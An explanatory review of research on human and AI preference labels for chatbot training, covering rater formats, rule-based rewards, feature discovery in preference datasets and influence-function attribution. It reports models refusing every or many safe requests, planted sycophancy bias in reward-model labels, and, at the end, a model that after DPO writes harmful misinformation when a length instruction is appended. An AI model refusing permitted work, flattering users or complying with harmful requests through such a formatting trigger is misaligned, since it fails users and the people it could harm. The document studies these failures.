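Raters for preference training usually choose between two answers, but they could also score each answer separately. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) compared these formats on 720 pairs from Anthropic's public data. The 33 raters, recruited through a graduate course, did both tasks at different times. In one, they scored each answer from 1 to 5 for "quality", which the instructions deliberately left undefined. In the other, they chose the better answer or said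 that neither was better.

A rater's two scores implied the same verdict as their direct choice in 60% of cases. In most of the other cases, the rater saw no difference in one format and a preference in the other. About 12% were outright reversals. Pairs that caused strong disagreement between raters in one format usually didn't in the other, with an overlap of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Some of this inconsistency would probably have appeared if the raters had done the same task twice, as it did in the study of "rather than". Dsouza and Kovatchev had no such repeats, so the 60% probably overstates the effect of the format. Still, a pair that seems to reveal a gap in the guidelines may be hard to judge in only one format.

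The question people are asked and the training they receive can also change how they turn their aims into choices. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, showed people pairs of short clips in which a vehicle collects coins on the way to a goal. A clip can be judged by the total points earned or by how close each move came to the best possible one, and the two methods can favor different clips.

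People trained in either method followed it closely. Changing only the question also shifted people's choices, though the effect was significant only for some methods and settings. When people had to apply their training to a new game, training in one method no longer had a measurable effect, perhaps because the task had become too tiring. The game's goals stayed the same throughout. Chatbot raters may likewise agree on what they want from an answer but judge it differently because they were taught different ways to compare answers.

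### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

OpenAI's instructions to raters had gaps when it was training models to handle unsafe requests. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting problems and a method meant to fix them. One problem was that raters preferred answers about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline. The researchers say that underspecified instructions leave raters to rely on personal biases, which can make a model overcautious or judgmental.

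An instruction about which answers to collect caused a more serious failure. For each request, raters generated four answers with a model and scored them from 1 to 7. The guidelines required diverse answers but didn't specify how many safe requests should include an example of a bad refusal. Only a third of them did. The data therefore contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones, and the first model trained on it refused every safe request in the test set.

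A gap in the instructions affected the model through the selection of answers, so this could happen even if the raters didn't prefer refusals. A researcher who saw only the finished model might have looked for overcautious raters instead. OpenAI fixed the data by replacing some answers to safe requests with refusals from a list of about 50, then trained a second model.

The new method breaks a policy into simple statements that are true or false, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response criticizes the user's request". An AI grader estimates the probability that each statement is true of an answer. Rules then specify which combinations are ideal, less good or unacceptable for each type of request. The total reward is

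total reward = reward model's score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + ...,

where each φ is mostly one of the grader's probabilities and each w is a weight. A computer sets the weights so that better answers, according to the rules, lead worse ones by at least one point.

Suppose the reward model gives a judgmental refusal 2.0 points and a polite one 1.5. The grader assigns the statement "this refusal is judgmental" a probability of 90% for the first and 5% for the second. With a weight of −2 on that statement, the totals become 0.2 and 1.4, so the polite refusal scores higher. Reinforcement learning uses these totals directly. The researchers needed only 518 hand-labeled answers to tune the grader's instructions, and they generated the examples for setting the weights automatically.

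Members of the research team compared three models by judging their answers without knowing which model had written each one. F1 here is twice the product of the first two columns divided by their sum.

| Training data or method | No disallowed content | No refusal of safe requests | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
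| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The model trained on human safety labels was the safest but refused about 15% of safe requests. The model with no safety training beat it on F1, mainly because it rarely refused anything. On a separate set of unsafe requests from real users, the model with no safety training avoided disallowed content only 69% of the time, compared with 96% for the model trained with rule-based rewards and nearly 100% for the one trained on human labels.

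The raters in this comparison also had detailed scoring guidelines, knew the policies and had labeled similar requests for months, so the gap between 97.1 and 91.7 doesn't simply measure the benefit of precise rules over vague ones. Several other things changed along with the rules, and any of them could explain part of the gap. An AI grader replaced the raters, and a model wrote the examples to order. The scores went straight into reinforcement learning instead of passing through a reward model trained on labels. The sample answers used for fine-tuning also differed.

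A somewhat narrower comparison adds the rules to the reward model trained on human safety labels, which reduced unnecessary refusals by 16%. But this change also adds an AI grader along with the rules. The method would make a real ablation easy because each statement is separate. A developer could remove the statement about judgmental language, reset the weights, retrain the model and check whether its refusals become more judgmental.

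### Specific and vague principles

An experiment with a mental health chatbot comes closer to this. In *Domain-Specific Constitutional AI*, Lyu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained small models to follow four written principles, with an AI grader choosing the answers that fit them better. One version used specific principles, such as including crisis resources like the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline. Another used vague ones, such as "ensure access to critical resources". A third used vague principles for crisis resources and professional help, and specific ones for the other two.

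Trained evaluators scored each model's answers to 100 questions on five criteria, for a maximum of 50 points:

| Principles | Total score | Response in critical situations | Providing crisis resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, no further training | 13.74 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| All four vague | 18.29 | 1.78 | 1.58 |
| Two vague, two specific | 19.45 | 1.25 | 2.23 |
| All four specific | 24.08 | 2.69 | 2.91 |

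Making two principles vague lowered the score by 4.63 points, which is 80% of the difference between the fully specific and fully vague versions. The comparison with the untrained model is weaker evidence about the principles, because that model also wasn't trained on the 5,000 clinical conversations.

The loss extended to matters those two principles didn't cover. The score for empowering users, for example, fell from 5.85 to 4.86. In critical situations, the mixed version did worse than the one with only vague principles, which is hard to explain if each specific principle just adds something. The principles may interact, or the models may differ by chance. Lyu and colleagues report only one score for each version, so distinguishing these explanations would require repeated training runs.

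A clause in this model's guidelines supported mentioning a US crisis line, whereas OpenAI's raters favored such answers without a written instruction. Two chatbots could therefore give a user in France the same useless number for different reasons. Deleting the clause might stop the first chatbot from doing this, but it would not affect the second.

### Whether AI graders can stand in for raters

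An AI grader would avoid carry-over, because a researcher can delete a clause from its prompt and start again with a grader that has no memory of the clause. It is also much cheaper than a person. AI graders do respond to written rules. When Ruggeri and colleagues removed the guidelines from language models' prompts, the models became much worse at identifying unfair contract terms and sexist comments.

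Language models may respond differently from people. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (September 2026), Reiter, Kern and colleagues had seven language models label the 3,000 tweets from the study of screen layouts. They used 12 task designs with the same definitions and ran each three times. The designs varied in whether the model answered both questions together, saw tweets singly or in groups of six, and had to state its confidence.

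Asking about hate speech and offensive language together lowered the share of tweets that people labeled offensive by about 6 percentage points, but raised the share that the models labeled offensive by about 2.7 points. Presenting tweets in groups led three models to label more tweets as hate speech and four to label fewer. An effect measured on one AI grader may therefore go in the opposite direction for people, or even for another AI grader.

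A model usually repeated its own labels when the design stayed the same (median kappa 0.91), but agreement fell to 0.76 when the design changed, so rerunning the same test doesn't reveal this sensitivity. Reiter and colleagues kept the wording of the definitions fixed, so they didn't test whether deleting a clause affects people and models in the same way. Their opposite reactions to layout are a good reason not to assume that it does.

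AI graders also judge differently from people when they have only a short text to go on. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave several AI graders the same descriptions of criteria from seven benchmarks. On every set of items with graded scales, the AI graders agreed more with each other than with the human labels. Most of the graders tended to give lower scores than people, above all on essays by English learners. People put 36.3% of scores in the top two levels, while none of the five graders in the main comparison put more than 4.2% there.

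The human raters may have followed conventions that the descriptions left out. But Rao and Callison-Burch had rewritten the descriptions, so some of these conventions may be in the raters' original instructions. The AI graders may also share habits from their training, such as a reluctance to give top scores. Another AI system, trained to choose among fixed answers, came close to the raters' usual accuracy on the essays, which doesn't fit the idea that the text lacked something essential. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest giving the AI graders the original instructions or sample essays, and giving the rewritten descriptions to untrained people. Nobody has yet run these tests on their data.

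A developer could still use AI graders to find clauses worth testing on people. If an AI grader supplies the training labels, the developer should run the ablation on that grader, because the model will learn that grader's habits.

### From labels to a trained chatbot

Most of these experiments measure only the labels. Kern and colleagues also trained classifiers, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports scores for reward models. OpenAI trained chat models but changed several things at once, and Lyu and colleagues trained chat models but used AI feedback. None of the studies changes a single guideline clause for human raters and then measures how a chat model trained on their labels behaves.

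*AIR* (2025) shows what the training half of such an experiment could look like. Every run trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on 30,000 preference pairs, and the experiments varied one part of the data at a time, such as the AI grader or the scoring method. The same setup could compare labels that people made with and without a clause.

Cost is probably one reason nobody has published this. Four cells with 30,000 pairs each require 120,000 comparisons. At Lambert's estimate of $1 to $10 or more per human comparison, the labels would cost at least $120,000 and could cost more than $1.2 million, before any training. A test that only compares labels, without training models, would cost $4,000 to $40,000 at the same rates with 1,000 pairs per cell.

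A developer could lower the cost by relabeling only the pairs the clause applies to and reusing the rest. Relabeling those pairs might be enough to change a model's behavior noticeably, since safety data made up only about 1% of the reward model's training data when OpenAI's first model learned to refuse every safe request.

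## Finding rules in the preference data that the guidelines do not contain

Guideline ablations need new labels, which someone studying a published dataset usually can't get. But they can use the existing labels to work out which features of an answer made raters more likely to choose it, describe each feature in plain language, and compare the list with the guidelines. A preference that no guideline covers may be an unwritten annotator convention.

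Suppose a pool's guidelines ask for helpful, truthful and harmless answers and warn against rambling, as OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT did. An analysis of the labels might turn up these four preferences:

| What the raters favored | Closest clause | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to help with crimes | Be harmless | Written rule |
| Longer answers | Don't ramble | Convention that overrides a rule |
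| Bulleted lists | Be helpful | Unclear |
| Fewer citations | None | Convention |

Researchers have often chosen a feature in advance, such as length or politeness, and tested whether raters favored it. But this method can't reveal a convention that nobody thought to test for.

### From pairs of answers to a list of preferences

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a way to find such features without naming them first. They applied it to seven public preference datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers, such as math problems.

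To measure how the two answers in each pair differ, the researchers first use an embedding model to convert each answer into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning, then subtract one answer's numbers from the other's. People can't interpret the result directly, so the researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that reconstructs each difference from a few features. They use 32 features per dataset, about four of which are active for a typical pair. A feature's value is positive if the first answer has more of some quality and negative if the second does.

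Next, the researchers show GPT-5 five pairs with high values on a feature and ask what distinguishes the answers, which produces descriptions such as "uses emojis". A smaller model then reads 300 other pairs and judges which answer fits the description better. They keep the description only if these judgments correlate significantly with the feature's values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features passed. When they replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis, a standard way to summarize data, only about five did.

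The labels come in only at the last step, a regression for each feature:

P(rater prefers A) = sigmoid(α + β × feature + γ × difference in length).

Here β is the effect of the feature, γ is the effect of length, and α accounts for any general preference for one side. Without the length term, a preference for long answers could look like a preference for anything that long answers tend to contain. The researchers then convert β into a change in win rate, which is the win rate of answers that have more of the feature than the other answer in the pair, minus the win rate of answers that have less. If the two sides are otherwise evenly matched, a change of −31 points means answers with more of the feature win about 34.5% of the time.

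Movva and colleagues compared the features with a reward model trained on the same labels to see how much of the raters' behavior the features capture. On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The figure was 93% for LMArena, a public site where users vote on chatbot answers, but only 30% for Anthropic's HH-RLHF. The features therefore miss most of what a reward model can learn from HH-RLHF, and the missing part could include conventions.

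Some raters for another dataset, Community Alignment, explained their choices in writing. An AI judge found that 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features.

The preferences differed greatly between datasets:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
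| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 points |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 points |

LMArena's users voted against refusals, often in favor of toxic content, while HH-RLHF's raters preferred answers that refused unethical requests. Flippant jokes helped an answer on LMArena and Reddit but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Developers often mix such datasets, which can give a model contradictory signals. LMArena's users were not hired to apply a developer's guidelines, so their votes against refusals didn't break a written rule. Those votes suggest what raters might choose if their guidelines never mentioned refusals.

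Community Alignment identifies its raters, so Movva and colleagues could estimate how much each preference varied from person to person. Raters generally disliked answers written in paragraphs instead of lists, with an average effect of −0.37, but the standard deviation between raters was 0.42, and an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Direct, practical suggestions had an average effect of 0.39 and a standard deviation of only 0.22, which suggests that about 4% of raters would lean the other way. The preference for direct suggestions is more widely shared, as a convention should be, but a guideline about helpfulness would probably cover it.

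### What the pairs allow raters to express

Labels can show raters' preference about a feature only if that feature differs between the two answers in a pair. If the answers in each pair always share an outlook, whether secular or traditional, the labels can't show which outlook the raters favor. Movva and colleagues call the features that differ within pairs "measurable preferences" and the features that predict raters' choices "expressed preferences".

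PRISM and Community Alignment gave participants the same instruction, to start conversations about values, but the two datasets yielded different features. In PRISM, answers about topics such as abortion differed in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. In Community Alignment, they differed in content, such as whether they discussed social justice or offered practical steps instead of advice about mindset. Movva and colleagues think the features probably differ because PRISM drew its answers from 21 language models, while Community Alignment asked a single model for four answers with "diverse values".

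Refusals appear in the list of preferences for PRISM's participants but not in the list for Community Alignment's raters, who may have seen too few refusals to show a preference. The lists alone therefore don't show that only PRISM's participants cared about refusals. The shared instruction told people what to discuss but not which answer to choose, so people in both projects were free to choose.

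Researchers can find out which preferences can be measured from a dataset before anyone has labeled it. They can use this to check whether a guideline could have affected the labels. For example, if no answer in the dataset contains a slur, a clause against slurs can't have affected any label.

### Intended and unintended features

An earlier paper, *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024), separated target features, which are the values a developer intends to teach, from spoiler features, which are other qualities that the reward model learns to reward by accident. For HH-RLHF, the researchers used two targets, helpfulness and harmlessness, and 17 spoilers, including eloquence and positive sentiment. GPT-4 Turbo marked which features each text had.

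They then estimated each feature's "feature imprint", the number of points it added to a reward model's score when the prompt and the other features stayed the same. They compared a reward model trained on three datasets with one trained on those three plus HH-RLHF. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the first model to 2.09 in the second, while the imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

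The first model already rewarded eloquence, and more strongly than the second did, so that preference probably came from the other datasets or from the underlying language model. Someone who tested only the second model might have attributed it to Anthropic's raters.

The second model still gave the rejected answer a higher score in 26% of HH-RLHF's pairs. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on only 34% of the pairs that both reward models got wrong, compared with 86% of those that both got right. Revel and colleagues partly blame noisy labels, but the raters may instead have followed a convention that the AI systems didn't follow. These figures don't show which explanation is correct.

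Spoilers aren't necessarily conventions. The targets in this study were the dataset's two broad aims, not the clauses of a document, and some raters would consider eloquence part of being helpful. The researchers also had to list the spoilers in advance, so they could have missed conventions they hadn't thought of.

### Turning labels back into principles

In constitutional AI, an AI grader compares answers using a written list of principles, called a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reversed this process by starting with the labels and looking for principles that would reproduce them. Their goal was to find the constitution c that maximizes

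agreement(original labels, labels from an AI grader that follows c),

with no more than a set number of principles in c.

A language model first reads each pair with its label and suggests principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". A program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. An AI grader then applies each principle to the pairs and either picks an answer or marks the principle as irrelevant. The researchers drop principles that don't help reproduce the labels or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs, and keep the best of the rest.

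They first tried this on labels they had made from known rules, such as preferring cats to dogs, and the inferred principles were often close to the real ones. They also used AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs with human labels, and reversed every label. An AI grader given principles inferred from half of the pairs matched 61% of the reversed labels in the other half, compared with 34% without the principles.

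With AlpacaEval's original labels, the inferred principles barely changed the grader's agreement with people, which was already high without them. High agreement is therefore weak evidence that people used those principles, since the grader may be matching their labels without relying on the principles. Findeis and colleagues also point out that a constitution loses some of the information in the labels, and that different constitutions can fit the same labels. For example, the same labels might yield "prefer the more detailed answer", which matches a guideline clause about completeness, or "prefer the longer answer", which doesn't.

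Movva and colleagues compared Inverse Constitutional AI with their own method, taking the top ten features from each on five datasets. Of their 50 features, 43 significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 from Inverse Constitutional AI, which missed the LMArena users' preferences for unsafe answers and for headings and lists. It tended to find broader principles, such as answering the question directly with specifics. These are less useful for finding conventions because they would match a clause in almost any guidelines.

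Several 2026 papers developed these ideas further. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) applies them to AI graders. In two of the methods it compares, the researchers train a network to predict the grader's choices and then extract features from it, so the features depend on what the grader prefers as well as on how the answers differ.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tested whether such a list predicts what a model will learn. They looked for concepts that distinguished chosen from rejected answers in Dolci, an open preference dataset, and then trained a model on that dataset with DPO. Their predictions for the dataset as a whole closely fit the changes in the model's answers, with an R² of 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit. Predictions for particular kinds of prompts fit less well, with an R² of 0.58.

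The predictions for particular prompts are probably more useful for comparison with guidelines, because many clauses apply only in certain situations. For example, if guidelines require refusing unsafe requests, a finding that raters favor refusals overall doesn't show whether they also favor refusing harmless requests for advice, which the guidelines don't ask for.

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, let people correct what a model infers about their preferences. Their example is a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Small classes are a more plausible reason than alphabetical order, but a standard preference model can treat both as equally likely. They had a language model suggest reasons for various choices, then condensed those reasons into a short list of preferences. After each choice, participants saw a few of the inferences in words and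 could remove them or change their strength.

In two preregistered experiments, 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 people chose movies. Using the listed preferences improved predictions of later choices, and participants' edits improved the predictions further. Researchers could similarly show raters an inferred rule and ask whether they had followed it. A "yes" would not prove that the rule had guided their choices, but if most raters said "no", researchers would have good reason to look for another explanation.

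### Did raters like the word "delve"?

AI-generated text overuses certain words, most famously "delve". In abstracts on PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, "delves" rose from 0.21 uses per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024. A popular explanation is that raters favored answers with such words. Guidelines are unlikely to have included a preference for "delve", so if raters had one, it would be a good candidate for an unwritten convention.

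Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, tested this explanation with 201 people in India. Participants chose between two ChatGPT abstracts for the same paper, one with several overused words and one with none. They leaned slightly against the overused words, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.174). They disliked abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they associated the word with AI. They showed no clear preference in the other pairs.

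The experiment was too weak to settle the question. Only 607 ratings counted, and ChatGPT had to use the chosen words whether or not they suited the paper, which may have made those abstracts worse.

Juzek and Ward (2025) used a better design in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They compared the base version of Meta's Llama 3.2 with the version after instruction and preference training, and listed the words that the trained version used more. "Nuanced", for example, rose from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words. They then had the trained version write hundreds of abstracts from the same keywords, and paired abstracts of nearly equal length, one with many of the listed words and one with few. They left out abstracts containing any of the 21 most notorious words, so this experiment didn't test "delve" itself.

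The researchers recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, where AI companies often hire raters, and asked which abstract they preferred overall. After careless or rushed responses were removed, 4,039 ratings remained. Participants chose the abstract with more of the listed words 52.4% of the time, a statistically significant result (chi-square test, p < 0.01).

But that test treats every rating as independent, although each person could rate 20 pairs. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs. They reported that its estimate of 52.4% differed significantly from zero, but the relevant comparison is with 50%, which would mean no preference. Their figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the plausible range is about 49% to 56%, which includes 50%.

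Even if the preference is real, it seems too small to explain the overuse on its own. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a 52.4% win rate corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.1. With β at 0.1, the reinforcement learning formula would multiply the odds of the favored abstract by about 2.6, but "nuanced" became more than 80 times as common. When the favored abstract contained "nuanced", participants chose it only 46.6% of the time. Other parts of training, or over-optimization, probably contributed.

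It is also unclear why raters would like these words. The raters may be younger than the critics of AI writing or speak a different variety of English, although the 2024 study found no sign that the words were especially common in any regional variety. Raters who skim unfamiliar text may also treat certain words as a sign of quality, which would be another shortcut, like judging answers by their length.

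### Citations without written criteria

Many projects don't tell raters how to weigh citations. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) write in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* that developers often leave the criteria open, especially with expert raters, and expect the reward model to learn them from the choices. The paper examines two datasets of paired answers to scientific questions, SciArena (12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers) and ResearchQA (169 comparisons).

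For each feature, they estimated how an answer's chance of being preferred changes when its advantage over the other answer on that feature grows by one standard deviation. They controlled for length and for how much content appeared in only one answer.

| Feature of the answer | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| More varied sources | +1.8 points | +11.7 points |
| More citations in total | −3.5 points | −6.5 points |
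| More mismatches between citations and reference list | – | −10.1 points |
| Greater length | −1.2 points (not significant) | +21.4 points |

In both datasets, raters favored answers that used a wider range of sources but cited them less often. This looks like a convention that experts may have brought from academic writing. Two separate groups of raters showed this preference, so it is less likely to be one group's quirk, although the second dataset is small. Length, by contrast, had a large effect in one dataset and none in the other.

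Hou and colleagues then gave the pairs to four AI graders and prompted them to consider "appropriate use of citations". In SciArena, the same increase in citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 12.8 points with Skywork and by 2.1 points with Llama, and had no significant effect with Gemma or Qwen. All four graders had the same clause, but it didn't specify how many citations are appropriate. A preference about citations can therefore match a written clause and still depend on the grader.

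### Deciding whether a preference matches a clause

Movva et al. and Hou et al. both emphasize that their results are correlations. The raters in Community Alignment, for example, tended to reject answers that emphasized sustainability. The examples suggest that they disliked such answers because sustainability wasn't relevant to the prompts, which a guideline clause about answering the user's question could easily cover. A political convention is a less likely explanation, since three-quarters of the raters described themselves as politically center or left-leaning. A reward model might still learn to penalize any mention of sustainability, because it can learn from a feature that didn't cause the raters' choices.

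A preference that seems to have no written source can also come from a vague clause such as "be helpful." Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied 1,396 participants in PRISM, who had stated how much they valued seven qualities before scoring chatbot answers from 1 to 100. Length wasn't one of those qualities, but it had the strongest association with the scores, and an increase of one standard deviation in length went with 5.6 more points. Participants also tended to see longer answers as more factual and informative, so raters who choose them may be trying to follow a clause about helpfulness.

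The result can also depend on how researchers measure a quality. Chen and colleagues first used simple text measures, such as the density of numbers and names for factual content. On average, people who cared more about a quality did not clearly give more weight to the matching text measure. But they gave higher scores to answers from models that other participants had perceived as strong on that quality. If the researchers had used only the text measures, they might have concluded that people's stated priorities had almost nothing to do with their scores.

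Someone also has to decide whether a clause about clarity, for example, covers a preference for headings and lists. None of these studies compared the preferences it found with the full guidelines the raters had received, so nobody knows how consistently people would make such decisions. Related results aren't encouraging. In the experiment with guideline-centered annotation, two raters agreed less often on which clause applied than on which label to give. AI graders also often disagreed about what OpenAI's Model Spec required.

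A researcher could have two people match features to clauses independently and report where they differ. The same people could then match the same features to another project's guidelines. If about as many features seem to match, the matching is probably too loose to show that a preference came from the raters' own guidelines.

A feature that still has no match is worth testing. Researchers can check whether it affects raters' choices by showing them pairs of answers that differ in that feature and as little else as possible. To find out whether it also affects the trained model, they would have to edit the labels and retrain.

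## Tracing a behavior back to labeled examples

Comparing preferences in the labels with the guidelines can reveal candidate conventions, but it doesn't show which of them affected the model. With data attribution, a researcher instead starts with something the trained model does and estimates which training examples caused it.

The most direct way to trace a behavior to a preference pair is to remove the pair, train the model again and check whether the behavior changes. Testing every pair in a dataset of 15,000 this way would take 15,000 training runs. Influence functions, a statistical method from the 1970s, use a single trained model to estimate the effect of removing each pair.

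### How an influence function works

Training looks for the parameters θ, the adjustable numbers inside a model, that give the lowest average loss over n examples. Suppose the developer gives one example, z, a little extra weight ε. The best parameters now minimize

average loss + ε × loss(z).

A gradient lists how fast a quantity would rise if each parameter increased. At the best parameters, the gradient of the total loss is zero. The extra weight on z upsets this balance, so the parameters have to move until the gradient is zero again. For a very small ε, this condition becomes

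H × (change in θ per unit of ε) + gradient of loss(z) = 0.

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that measures how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Solving for the change in θ gives −H⁻¹ × gradient of loss(z). If f is a measure of the behavior, such as the model's loss on examples that show it, the chain rule then gives

influence of z on f = −(gradient of f) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of loss(z)).

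Removing z is the same as setting ε to −1/n, so the predicted effect of removal is the influence times −1/n.

The gradient of loss(z) measures how the example pushes on the parameters, and it is large when the model assigns the label a low probability. The inverse Hessian converts this push into a change in the parameters. If the rest of the data tightly constrains a parameter, the loss curves steeply there and the same push changes it less. The gradient of f then picks out the part of the change that affects the behavior.

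The Paris example has only one parameter, the long answer's lead over the short one. If raters choose the long answer in 73 of 100 comparisons, the best lead is about 1 point and H is 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.197. A label for the long answer has a gradient of −0.27, and one for the short answer has a gradient of 0.73. If f is the lead itself, its gradient is 1, so the influences are 0.27 / 0.197 = 1.37 and −0.73 / 0.197 = −3.70. In this case it is easy to check the predictions by refitting the model:

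| Labels removed | Predicted change in the lead | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for the long answer | −0.014 | −0.014 |
| 1 for the short answer | +0.037 | +0.038 |
| 20 for the long answer | −0.27 | −0.32 |

Each label for the short answer matters more because the model predicts that the long answer will win. The prediction for removing 20 labels is too small because the formula assumes that each removal leaves everything else almost unchanged.

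Large models need approximations, since the Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter. Even if a developer trains only 42 million of a model's parameters, the full Hessian would have nearly two quadrillion entries. The derivation also assumes that training has reached a single best set of parameters, which language models don't have.

### Finding biased labels behind a reward model

In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) made the method practical for reward models. They used DataInf, an existing approximation that replaces the inverse Hessian with a calculation based on products of gradients. They also compressed each pair's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 pairs, compression took about 11 hours, and computing the influence scores then took 92 seconds.

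In their method, f is the reward model's loss on a validation set, a separate set of pairs that represents the standard the researcher cares about. A training pair with positive influence raises that loss, so it pulls the reward model away from the standard.

To test this, they planted biases in 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF. In one version, they flipped 6.56% of the labels so that the longer answer was marked as preferred. In another, they flipped 4.17% in favor of the more sycophantic answer, as judged by two language models. They trained a Llama-3-8B reward model on each version. To detect length bias, they used a "Concise" validation set of 2,629 pairs in which the chosen answer was shorter. For sycophancy, they used 171 pairs in which the chosen answer was less sycophantic.

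The measure of success was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen flipped pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unflipped one. Guessing would give 0.5. Influence functions reached 0.80 for length and 0.71 for sycophancy, while the other scoring methods reached at most about 0.6. Influence functions also caught more flipped pairs than GPT-4o did at the same false-alarm rate.

An AUC of 0.80 still leaves many false alarms when flipped labels are rare. To catch 80% of the labels flipped for length, the detector also flags about a third of the others, giving roughly 790 correct flags and 4,700 false ones. A much simpler rule, flagging every pair in which the longer answer won, would catch all the flipped labels but probably flag more than half of the rest. Min and colleagues didn't include that rule in their comparison.

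The results depend heavily on the validation set. When the researchers used pairs in which the chosen answer was longer, the AUC for length bias fell to 0.20, so the ranking was nearly backwards. With concise pairs from a different dataset, the AUC was 0.62. The set's size mattered much less, and about 50 pairs were enough. A researcher therefore has to suspect a convention before building a validation set that can reveal it.

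The researchers also looked for bias in the original labels. Four people, two of them authors of the paper, compared the answers again without seeing the original choices:

| | Disagreed with the original label | Agreed | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pairs flagged for length | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 random pairs | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| 100 pairs flagged for sycophancy | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| 100 random pairs | 33 | 59 | 8 |

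Min and colleagues call the disagreements mislabeled pairs. In the length test, many of the chosen answers did contain factual errors. But Anthropic had largely let its crowdworkers follow their own intuitions, so a disagreement about tone may just mean that the four people had different habits from the original raters. The method found labels that conflict with a chosen standard, but it did not show that the guidelines contained that standard.

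Flipping the flagged labels and retraining raised the reward model's accuracy on the Concise set from 49.9% to 59.4% when the researchers flipped as many labels as they had planted, and to 64.1% when they flipped 50% more. A model trained on the original labels scored 58.5%, so the larger correction went beyond undoing the planted bias. But accuracy on pairs where the longer answer was better fell from 44.9% to 38.1%. Across both kinds of pairs, even the model trained on the original labels was right only about 49% of the time. These results are therefore stronger evidence that retraining shifted the model toward short answers than that it improved the model.

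### Comparing a rater's strategy with an expert's

In another experiment, Min and colleagues simulated an expert, Alice, who has time to label only a few pairs of answers, and a less skilled rater, Bob, who labels thousands. They used HelpSteer2, a dataset of answers that people had scored for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each simulated rater multiplies these scores by their own weights, adds up the results and picks the answer with the higher total. Alice gives correctness the most weight and subtracts points for verbosity. One version of Bob gives verbosity nearly three times as much weight as correctness.

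The researchers trained a reward model on Bob's 8,218 labels and calculated how each label influenced the model's loss on Alice's 432 labels. They treated the half of Bob's labels with the most harmful influence as probable mistakes. They then used a support vector machine, a standard classification method, to find the weights that best separated those labels from the rest, and Bob adopted the new weights.

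Across five versions of Bob, agreement with Alice rose by an average of 15.8 percentage points, from about 73%. The reward model's accuracy rose by only 2.2 points. Two methods that measured distances between examples instead of influence made Bob worse.

A developer could use the same idea to compare a rater pool with its own staff. If the pool's estimated weight on verbosity were high and no clause in the guidelines rewarded verbosity, that would suggest an unwritten convention. But Alice and Bob differ only in how much they care about correctness and verbosity, while real raters may also disagree about how correct or verbose an answer is.

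### Matching directions inside the model

Researchers can also connect a behavior with training data by using activations instead of gradients. Activations are the long lists of numbers a model produces to represent text internally as it processes it. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri used activations to trace a behavior of OLMo 2 7B, an open model with public versions from before and after DPO.

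Before DPO, the model refused a request to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After DPO, it still refused the plain request but complied 95% of the time when the user added "(no more than 50 words)". Adding a formatting instruction to other harmful requests had a similar effect.

The researchers compared two difference vectors, each the result of subtracting one list of activations from another:

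- Behavior vector: activations for the later model's response minus those for the earlier model's response to the same prompt, averaged over 150 harmful requests with formatting instructions.
- Pair vector: activations for the chosen response minus those for the rejected response in a DPO training pair.

They computed all the activations with the earlier model. They then ranked the training pairs by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated in direction and −1 if they are opposite:

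cosine similarity = (behavior vector · pair vector) / (length of one × length of the other).

In the highest-ranked pairs, which scored about 0.59, the chosen response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused. In the lowest-ranked pairs, which scored about −0.6, the chosen response refused.

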